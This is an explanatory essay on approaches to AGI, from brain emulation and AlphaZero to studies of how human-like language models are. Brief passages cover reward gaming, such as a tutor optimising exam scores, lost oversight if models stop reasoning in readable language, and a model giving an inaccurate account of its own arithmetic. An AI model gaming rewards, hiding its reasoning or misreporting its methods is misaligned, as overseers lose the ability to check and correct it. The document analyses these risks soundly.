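Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. If researchers copy the parts accurately, the intelligence should appear even if nobody can explain it, just as someone could copy a book in a language they cannot read. But researchers still have to know which details of the brain matter and which they can leave out. The worm example suggests that neuroscientists do not yet know this, and they can find out only by learning what the parts do.

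That knowledge would be useful long before anyone had a complete copy. Someone who understood how the cortex learns could write a program that learns the same way, leave out everything that only keeps cells alive, and run it on ordinary chips. The program would be partly human at most. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

Copying the brain could still produce AGI first if the brain turned out to be too complex to explain but not too hard to scan. That seems unlikely to happen soon. Even by Asimov Press's estimate, a full wiring diagram of a mouse brain is about five years of work away, and language models can already do a very wide range of tasks without a wiring diagram of any animal. If AGI does not exist already, its first version will probably not be a copied brain.

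### From a human copy to a superhuman one

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would have only ordinary abilities. To exceed those abilities, its owners could run it faster, make more copies of it or change it. Bostrom later divided superintelligence in general into the similar types of speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

How fast a computer could run a brain emulation depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If 10¹⁸ calculations per second are enough to run the emulation at the speed of a living brain, a computer capable of 10²⁰ could run it 100 times faster, and the emulation could complete a four-year degree in about 15 days. But if the emulation needed 10²² calculations per second, the same computer would run it at a hundredth of normal speed, and one day of its life would take more than three months. Even a fast emulation would often have to wait for the outside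 world, since a chemical reaction or a clinical trial takes the same time however quickly the researcher thinks.

Copying an emulated brain would cost much less than the first scan. A company could train one emulated engineer and then run a thousand copies, all already trained. They could divide up a project and would understand each other unusually well. They would also share the same blind spots, at least until their experiences made them different, so a thousand copies of one engineer might solve fewer problems than a thousand different engineers. Each copy would also need its own computing power, and at first, running one might cost far more than a human salary.

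Running faster and in many copies would let an emulation do more of what the original person could do with enough time or help. This might be enough to outperform every living expert in some fields, but a given mind might never have certain ideas, however long it worked. Overcoming that limit would require changing the mind itself, for instance by enlarging its working memory or adding neurons to its cortex.

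Such experiments would be much easier with emulation than with surgery. A researcher could save a copy of the emulation, make a change, test it, and restore the copy if the change did harm. But if emulations can suffer, as Dietrich and colleagues fear any machine with a human-like psychology would, each failed experiment might hurt someone. Finding improvements by trial and error among trillions of synapses would also be slow. To do better, researchers would need to understand how the brain produces intelligence, and with that knowledge they might prefer to design a new mind for computers instead of altering an emulated one.

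## Designs that do not copy the human mind

A generally intelligent machine may not have to work like a person, even if people are the only generally intelligent beings on Earth. Its designers could use any method that gives good results, including methods that no brain could carry out.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The science writer Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length, reports that several leading AI researchers now see it as a catalyst. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what each kind of system can do, from thermostats and amoebae to people, and then find out which mechanisms explain the differences. He wanted this to replace the division of the world into things with minds and things without. He expected many sharp divisions among these systems rather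 than a single scale. A crow can find food in an unfamiliar city, and Deep Blue could beat a world chess champion. Legg and Hutter's formula would score both, but the scores would not show most of the differences between them.

Sloman later paired this "design space" with a "niche space" of requirements that a design might have to meet. A design can meet one set of requirements and fail another, so he did not expect any single architecture to be the right one. The space Shanahan (2018) describes in *The Space of Possible Minds* includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every possible form of AI. On the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds, and compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

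*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a program and argues that there are infinitely many. For example, one could copy a mind whose favourite number is 7 and change the number to 8, then 9, and so on. This shows that there are many possible minds but not that they are varied, since all of them could be human apart from their favourite number. Animals are better evidence of variety, but no other known animal can do as many things as people can, so it remains possible that only minds fairly similar to ours are general.

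### The comparison with aircraft

People who expect AGI to be unlike us often compare it to an aeroplane. A bird flaps its wings to stay up and to move forwards, whereas an aeroplane has fixed wings to hold it up and an engine to push it. The aeroplane flies faster than any bird and carries far more. Birds, bats and insects were once the only working examples of powered flight, so the comparison refutes the argument that engineers must copy the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence.

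The comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds, doesn't prove that a non-human AGI is possible. Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence. Aeroplanes also do only part of what birds do, since they can't land on a branch or find their own food. Similarly, a machine could be far better than people at some kinds of thinking without being general.

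Aeroplanes and birds both stay up by pushing air downwards with their wings, and the Wright brothers based their method of steering partly on watching birds twist their wingtips. The comparison between aeroplanes and birds is therefore an argument against copying every detail of the brain, but not against borrowing its principles, as NeuroAI researchers hope to do.

### What computers make possible

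In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The table covers most of these advantages. Its information on the time needed to raise a person comes from Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012).

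| Feature | Brain | Computer | Would a brain emulation share the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Up to about 200 times per second | About 2 billion times per second | Yes |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second | Yes |
| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons | A warehouse of processors or more | Partly: more processors could run more copies, but a larger mind would need a new structure |
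| Copying | Two to three decades to raise and train an adult | The time it takes to copy a file | Yes |
| Editing | Surgery, drugs or slow practice | Changing a file and keeping the old version | Yes, if anyone knows what to change |
| Sharing memories | Teaching | Exchanging data files | Not at first, because emulations would lack a common format for memories |
| Specialised abilities | Those that evolved, such as vision | New ones, for instance for programming | Only if someone adds them |

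Signal speed limits how large a mind can be while still working as a unit. Suppose a signal has to cross the system and return within a hundredth of a second. At 120 metres per second, the system can be at most 60 centimetres across. At the speed of light, it could be 1,500 kilometres across.

A processor switches ten million times as often as a neuron, but a digital mind would not necessarily think ten million times as fast, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a processor needs many steps to reproduce what they do in one. The processor's speed advantage is greatest for long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Bostrom estimates that the brain cannot fit many more than a hundred consecutive steps into a second.

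Adding processors also has limits. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from n processors as 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n), where f is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If f is 95%, a thousand processors finish the work only about 20 times as fast as one. An AI with more processors could still consider more possibilities in the same time, which might act like a larger working memory. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once.

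Any mind stored on a computer could be copied and edited, which Bostrom classes as software advantages. Whether it could share memories or gain new specialised abilities depends much more on its design. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. Just as people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, a machine with this sense might easily recognise that two very different programs do the same calculation.

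A designer can also leave out whatever the task doesn't require. Sotala collects estimates that an AGI might need only 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ calculations per second, compared with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for a brain emulation. These are guesses about a machine nobody had designed, so they show only that copying the brain may take more computation than its abilities require.

Sotala expects that engineers could make an AGI easy to understand and modify. That might be true of a program with clearly labelled parts, but a neural network with billions of weights is not much easier to read than a brain. An AGI built from such a network could be as easy to copy as any file but still very hard to improve by hand.

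### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the clearest case of skill gained without human examples. It used reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the exact rules, a way to represent the board and moves, a neural network suited to grids, and the typical number of legal moves. They also cut off very long games, but they supplied no human games or advice on strategy.

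For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At first the network's weights are random, so its choices are too. AlphaZero improves on these choices by searching before each move in training. It explores 800 possible continuations, favouring moves that look promising and moves it has rarely tried. It then usually plays one of the moves it explored most often.

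After the game, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the predicted one. The sum runs over the legal moves, where p is the probability the network assigned to each move and π is the share of the search spent on it. The last term discourages large weights.

Suppose there are two legal moves, and the network assigns them probabilities of 10% and 90%, but AlphaZero then spends 60% of its search on the first. The middle term is about 1.42. It would fall to 0.67 if the network had assigned 60% and 40%. If the network had predicted a result of 0.2 and AlphaZero lost, the first term would be (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. Training reduces these terms, which brings the network's move probabilities closer to the result of the search, and the next search starts from these better probabilities. AlphaZero plays against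 itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

The program played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. The program could do this partly because 5,000 processors generated games and a single network learned from all of them, the kind of shared learning Bostrom described.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi it beat the champion program, Elmo, by 90 games to 8, with two draws.

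AlphaZero depended on the exact rules of its games, which let it work out the consequences of any move without making it and determined the winner without a human judge. Medicine has no comparable rules. Nobody can calculate exactly what a treatment will do to a patient, and doctors may disagree about whether the outcome was good.

AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each trained player was a narrow AI. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

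AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but some of its play still resembled ours. It discovered the 12 most common human openings, presumably because they are good moves whoever plays them. It also found new strategies that changed how people play. If some ideas are useful to any mind, as good openings are to any chess player, an AGI designed from scratch might rediscover many of ours.

### The bitter lesson

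In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a task into a program. This helps at first but eventually holds the program back. He argues that as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it outperform such programs, and that the two most important of these methods are search and learning.

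Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching an enormous number of moves. Many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people didn't play that way. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton concludes that developers should build in the ability to make discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

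This is good evidence against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, as the makers of expert systems did. It is weaker evidence against learning from people, since the successful speech and vision systems learned from recordings and pictures that people had transcribed or labelled. Large language models partly fit Sutton's lesson because they use huge amounts of computing and few hand-written rules, but almost everything they first learn comes from human writing.

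His argument also counts more against cognitive architectures, which rely on theories of how people think, than against whole brain emulation.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to extend AlphaZero's way of learning to the real world. They accept that systems like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Language models made AI far more general, but Silver and Sutton think imitating people will not produce superhuman ability in many important fields. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained nature through spirits, and it could have discovered physics only by testing its beliefs against the world.

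Silver and Sutton propose systems that learn continuously for months or years, act through computers and instruments, and get rewards from measurable results. If a human expert rates cake recipes before anyone bakes them, the system is rewarded only for recipes that sound good to the expert. Someone who eats the cake can report whether the recipe worked. Silver and Sutton count this report as experience, even though it comes from a person, because the person is judging a consequence of what the system did.

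Their main example of progress is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated about 100 million more while a computer checked its attempts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. Moving from board games to mathematics is a larger step than moving to another board game, because mathematical problems are far more varied, but a proof checker gives feedback as exact as the rules of chess do.

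Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rewarded a language model for correct answers and let it develop its own ways of solving problems. That model had already learned from human text. Other companies now use similar training, mostly in addition to human data. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence. He has long argued that only reinforcement learning can take AI beyond human knowledge.

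Real experience is also much slower to collect than games of chess. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, but no system can run drug trials that quickly. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn a "world model", which predicts the effects of its actions, and use it to plan. But a learned model may be wrong about the unfamiliar situations in which a discovery would be most useful, whereas AlphaZero's simulated games were always correct. Silver and Sutton also suggest that slow physical experiments could hold self-improving AI to a safer pace.

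### Alien and natural-like AGI

Howard Schneider, who designs cognitive architectures, classifies AGI by its mechanisms. He calls a design "natural-like" if it includes mechanisms found in mammals. Such a design must learn throughout its life, start with some innate knowledge, and constantly predict what its senses will detect. It must also link features such as colour and position into whole objects, and organise information in maps like those animals use to navigate. If it can also reason fully about causes and analogies, it is "human-like" as well. He calls any AGI that is not natural-like "alien".

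In 2023 Schneider compared ChatGPT, his example of an alien design, with his own natural-like architecture, which was still largely conceptual. He argued that his architecture could solve a simple problem with its basic mechanisms, while ChatGPT had difficulty with it. A comparison on a single problem is far too little evidence to rank two kinds of design, and language models have improved greatly since then.

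His more lasting point is that an alien system may do a human job well for a long time and then fail in a way no person would. An employer knows roughly what mistakes to expect from a tired bookkeeper, but has less idea what to expect from a machine that reaches the same answers in a different way. The word "alien" is little help in predicting these mistakes, since it covers every design that lacks the mammalian mechanisms. ChatGPT, which learned from human writing, and AlphaZero, which learned without human examples, would both count as alien if they were general.

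### Doubts about unfamiliar minds

The human brain is a working example of the general intelligence that a brain emulation would copy, but non-human designs have no such example. AIXI is a mathematical description of a general agent that isn't human, and no computer can run it. AlphaZero reached superhuman skill without learning from human examples, but only in one game at a time.

If emulation is possible, there is some reason to expect that non-human designs are possible too. Researchers might enlarge an emulation's working memory from four items to forty, then add a sense for computer code. After enough changes like these, the result would no longer be a human mind, but there is no obvious point at which it would have to stop being general. The argument is much weaker for designs that share nothing with the brain than for minds a few changes away from ours.

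Open-ended goals such as "improve my fitness" are a harder problem because they have no exact score, unlike winning a game of chess. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns the user's request into a reward, perhaps based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjusts the reward when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work. It also argues that a system can go beyond human knowledge without giving up human language, because language can express new observations as well as old answers.

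Under the proposal, a machine can take its goals from people and still find its own ways of reaching them. But a tutoring system rewarded for Spanish exam results might train its student to pass exams without being able to hold a conversation. The system could use the student's complaints to correct this. Feedback is less useful when the harm is slow, hidden or impossible to undo, and Silver and Sutton admit that feedback cannot guarantee the system will have the right goals.

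An unfamiliar mind might also be hard to recognise. Yampolskiy warns that IQ tests are heavily biased against non-human intelligence. A machine could do badly on a test that assumes human senses or common sense and still be very capable at other tasks. This bias matters less for definitions based on work, which depend only on the finished product.

Predicting such a mind is harder, though it doesn't require full understanding. Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully understand a mind with far more possible states than their own, but engineers can predict most of what a phone will do even though nobody can consider all its possible states. A chess player who can't guess AlphaZero's next move can still be confident of losing, because the player knows that AlphaZero's goal is to win. People might not know the goal of a more general machine.

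Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They expect machines to find more efficient ways to reason than human language. At present, developers can read the reasoning a language model writes down, even if it is an imperfect guide to how the model reached its answer. They would lose this evidence if the model reasoned in its own code. AlphaProof avoids part of the problem because a computer can check every step of its finished proofs, however strangely it found them, but no such checker exists for a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

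## Whether language models are human-like or a new kind of mind

Large language models don't fit well into either the human-based or the non-human category. They first learn from human writing, so they pick up human ideas, arguments and mistakes. But they learn by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, which no person does, and nobody designed them to reproduce the parts of a mind. It is hard to tell how human-like they are, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways, as a schoolchild and a calculator do.

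### Predicting people's choices

Centaur is the largest attempt to make a language model behave like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, wanted one model that could predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They collected 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as plain text. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's Llama 3.1 on these sessions. They left its 70 billion weights unchanged and trained only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far.

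Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held back. On average, it gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments (geometric means, converted from the log-likelihoods in the paper). Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three.

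*Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, and objections soon followed. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four, and on two of them even with only the list of past choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time, Centaur mostly didn't follow it. They concluded that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers and doesn't understand the tasks.

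The test with the false instruction to choose J is weaker than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict a person's choices, and the rest of the text showed that this person did not choose J every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction too. Centaur also did best with the original text, which means it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks were too few to refute the general approach but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

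Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on the same sessions, then hid what the participants had seen and what feedback they had received. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training, so past choices alone cannot explain their success. A model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants in the old experiments as well as Centaur did. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best model that had never seen the training sessions. The extra training seems to have taught the models a lot about those 160 experiments and much less about people in general.

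Predicting someone's next move is also easier than behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses between two buttons 100 times. The first button pays more often for the first 50 choices, then the second does. Someone who notices the change after a few losses might press the first button 55 times in a row, then the second 45 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the last 99 presses, but a program that used the rule to make its own choices would never switch buttons.

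Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on its own in a task like this. It adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama was worse at prediction but switched more appropriately. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that same task, but they compared different statistics, which may explain some of the conflict. In a third task, which Centaur had not been trained on, it often kept applying a card-sorting rule after the rule had changed, and did so much more than people do.

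Centaur is therefore good evidence that a language model can predict human choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but poor evidence that it makes choices as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism, so it is a model of behaviour and not of thinking. Centaur also provides little evidence about ordinary language models, because Llama needed extra training to become this human-like. Oh and Gobet cite a later result from Binz's group that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant makes it behave less like people. If so, the chatbots most people use behave less like people than the raw models they are built from.

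### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with human brain activity. They have people read sentences in a brain scanner and give the same sentences to a model. Then they fit a formula that predicts the activity in each part of the brain from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, and test it on sentences they left out of the fitting. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues found in *The neural architecture of language* (2021) that the best models predicted nearly all of the brain activity that was predictable, given the noise in the recordings. Binz and colleagues did something similar with 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a scanner. Centaur's internal numbers predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur was not trained on brain data.

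These results are easy to overrate. A language model produces thousands of numbers for every word, and some weighted sum of them will track almost anything that varies with the text, including sentence length. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses data that such studies often use. When researchers pick test items at random, many come from just before or after a training item, and brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later. With test items picked this way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist, objects more generally on his University of Bristol page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, that researchers often draw causal conclusions about neural networks from correlations.

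In a related paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks that get good enough will all represent the world in roughly the same way. For each picture in a captioned set, they listed the other pictures that a vision model treated as most similar to it, and the other captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption. The more picture-caption pairs the two lists shared, the more the models agreed. Better language models agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. But the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot.

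Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get bigger. After a correction for this, most of the agreement about overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. The remaining agreement is some reason to think the world itself pushes learners, including people, towards similar categories. It could also arise because people took the pictures and wrote the captions, so both kinds of model learned what people find worth noticing.

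Even if a machine's representations closely resembled a person's, that would not show that it had the same goals. A language model trained only on written records of chess games developed an internal representation of the board and an estimate of the opponent's skill. A human player has both too, but uses them to try to win, whereas the model was trained to predict the next move, including a weak player's blunders.

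### A workspace inside Claude

Stronger evidence of a likeness came from Anthropic in July 2026. It concerns global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain why people are aware of so little of what their brains do. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness, such as recognising faces or keeping us upright. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can read it, and we can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Because the workspace holds very little, information has to compete for entry. In the brain, a picture that is just visible enough sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity, which neuroscientists call "ignition", after about a quarter of a second. The activity from a slightly fainter picture dies away.

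Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes each token in a series of layers. A long list of numbers, h, carries what the model has worked out so far, and each layer adds to it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change to the list at one layer would change the list at the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts:

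J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h_layer)

Multiplying the list at a middle layer by J and converting the result into word scores, as the model does at its final layer, shows which words the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them in the current text. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these words capture.

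In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the J-space, followed by "seven" in later layers. In another test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

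Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. People, too, can perform practised skills without the information they use to report on them.

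When the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, the model could still classify sentences and pick out facts from a text, but its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the J-space otherwise would.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-space because the model could put its contents into words, so counting that as a discovery would be circular. They did not build its other properties into the method. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but it influenced what the model reported far more than the rest did. For example, they split the model's representation of a concept in two and swapped each part separately. Swapping the J-space part put the intended new word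 among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the much larger remainder.

Some tests were less clear. If the J-space makes information available to every process, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did, but across 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first only 76 times. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Swaps with numbers worked least well.

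Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, assess the parallel in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited the commentary, and the two stand to benefit from a result that supports their theory, but they proposed tests that could have counted against it. They asked whether anything like ignition occurs, and Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two countries' names. In the early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the two names. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it settled sharply on one country or the other. The researchers still don't know whether this happens through competition, as it does in the brain.

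Dehaene and Naccache also list large differences. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each token and can carry it forward only through the text or its record of earlier tokens. The brain seems to have special neurons with long fibres for its workspace, while the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The J-space may also hold more ideas at once, around six across the layers versus three or four in human working memory, though the two are hard to compare.

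None of this settles whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, while Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness consists only of the right kind of information processing. But Gurnee and colleagues found good evidence that Claude has a division of labour similar to the one the theory describes in people. They changed the contents of the J-space and saw the model's reasoning change, whereas brain-prediction studies show only correlations. Nobody designed this division of labour into Claude, so many kinds of mind might arrive at it if they had to reason in several steps. If so, finding it in a machine would be weak evidence that the machine is human-like in other ways.

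### Where the likeness ends

A language model can do addition by different steps from those a person would use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer at around 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

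Dehaene and Naccache point out that people, too, often invent accounts of their own thinking, and will even defend a choice they never made if an experimenter secretly switches the options. But a child who describes carrying the 1 usually learned to add that way. The model learned to add by predicting text and learned to explain addition by predicting other text, and nothing required its explanation to match its method.

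Longer calculations look more like the way a person does them. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21 first, then 42, then 49, the order in which a person would calculate them. So a model might take the same steps as a person but carry out each step differently.

Training on text also affects the mistakes that models make. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same. People also find likely sentences easier to read, but someone who decodes one letter at a time has no reason to do so much worse on unlikely ones.

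The effect shrank but persisted in models that reason at length before answering. In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers found that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. These models are now old, and a current model could write a short program that decodes any such message perfectly, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. It should be largest in tasks where the model has no tool that gives exact answers and nobody checks the steps.

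The plainest difference is how much text models need. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained the Llama model behind Centaur on about 15 trillion tokens, which a child would need more than a million years to hear at that rate. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and is born with a brain shaped by evolution, so words are only part of what the child learns from. LeCun's estimate of how much data a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes is meant to make this point.

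Part of the gap may come from what models learn rather than how they learn it. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the best entries have done well on tests of grammar. Models trained on trillions of words also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child knows. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples. Whether it counts as a slow or fast learner depends on whether its training is counted, much as it does in Chollet's formula.

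### Human tests and human mistakes

These differences affect how much a human test can reveal about a machine. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain an addition learns whether the pupil can do others, because pupils usually describe the method they used. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly explained a method it hadn't used, so its explanation was no evidence that it would get the next sum right. Mismatches like this are one reason models' abilities are uneven, and they mean that researchers cannot assume a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

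Researchers can sometimes check whether a test depends on similar things in animals and language models. An animal can learn without awareness that a sound comes with a puff of air if the two overlap. If a second or two separates them, learning the link seems to require awareness, at least according to the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a similar test for Claude, and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey devised sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between them, but not when the two were adjacent. This is some evidence that the test depends on similar things in animals and Claude. Nobody has done the same for the tests of planning, judgement or social skill that matter most to definitions based on human abilities.

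Analogies with people also predict some of a model's failures. People told not to think of a white bear think of one more often than people told nothing. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect in Claude: a concept appeared in the J-space more often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. A long list of things to avoid would probably distract a model too.

Other failures can be explained only by how the model learned. GPT-4 was much worse at moving letters 12 places along the alphabet than 13, because people on the internet often use 13 and rarely use 12. A person who can do one doesn't find the other much harder. Similarly, a pharmacist who calculates common doses correctly can probably calculate a rare one too, but it is safer to test a language model on rare doses separately, even after it has got a thousand common ones right.

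## Whether AGI has already been built

Some researchers and executives think AGI already exists, even though current systems make odd mistakes. They date its arrival anywhere from 2023 to September 2026, depending on how much they think a machine must be able to do to qualify. Others think no current system comes close, and a few think no system ever will.

### The claims of 2023

In 2023, Microsoft researchers made an early claim of AGI in a paper on GPT-4, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to Krakauer, it showed the model solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of mental abilities. In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that AGI "has been achieved internally", then took it back within hours. Marcus (2023)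 acknowledges in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that Altman may have been joking.

That autumn Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a more lasting argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argue that language models are general in five ways: they cover almost any topic, do many kinds of task, can process images and sound as well as text, work in dozens of languages, and can take on a new task from a description. The last matters most to the argument. For example, someone can ask a model for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites of equal length, such as "give" and "take". The model can attempt the task without any training on it, whereas earlier programs did only what their engineers had prepared them for.

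Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison overstates what the models can do. ENIAC could in principle do any calculation with enough time and memory, so its successors only had to be faster, larger and more reliable. A language model that cannot form lasting memories will not gain that ability by running faster.

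They also admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but say that fixing every flaw would take a superintelligence. That is true, but a competent person has far fewer flaws than those models without being superintelligent, and a machine could too.

### Whether language opens every other task

Agüera y Arcas has since explained why training on text might produce such broad abilities. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026. To predict text well, a network has to learn something about every subject the text covers. Once it can follow language, people can give it any task they can describe. It can also use other programs for tasks it does badly.

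People can lose language and still reason. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas responds that language and reasoning cannot be cleanly separated in language models.

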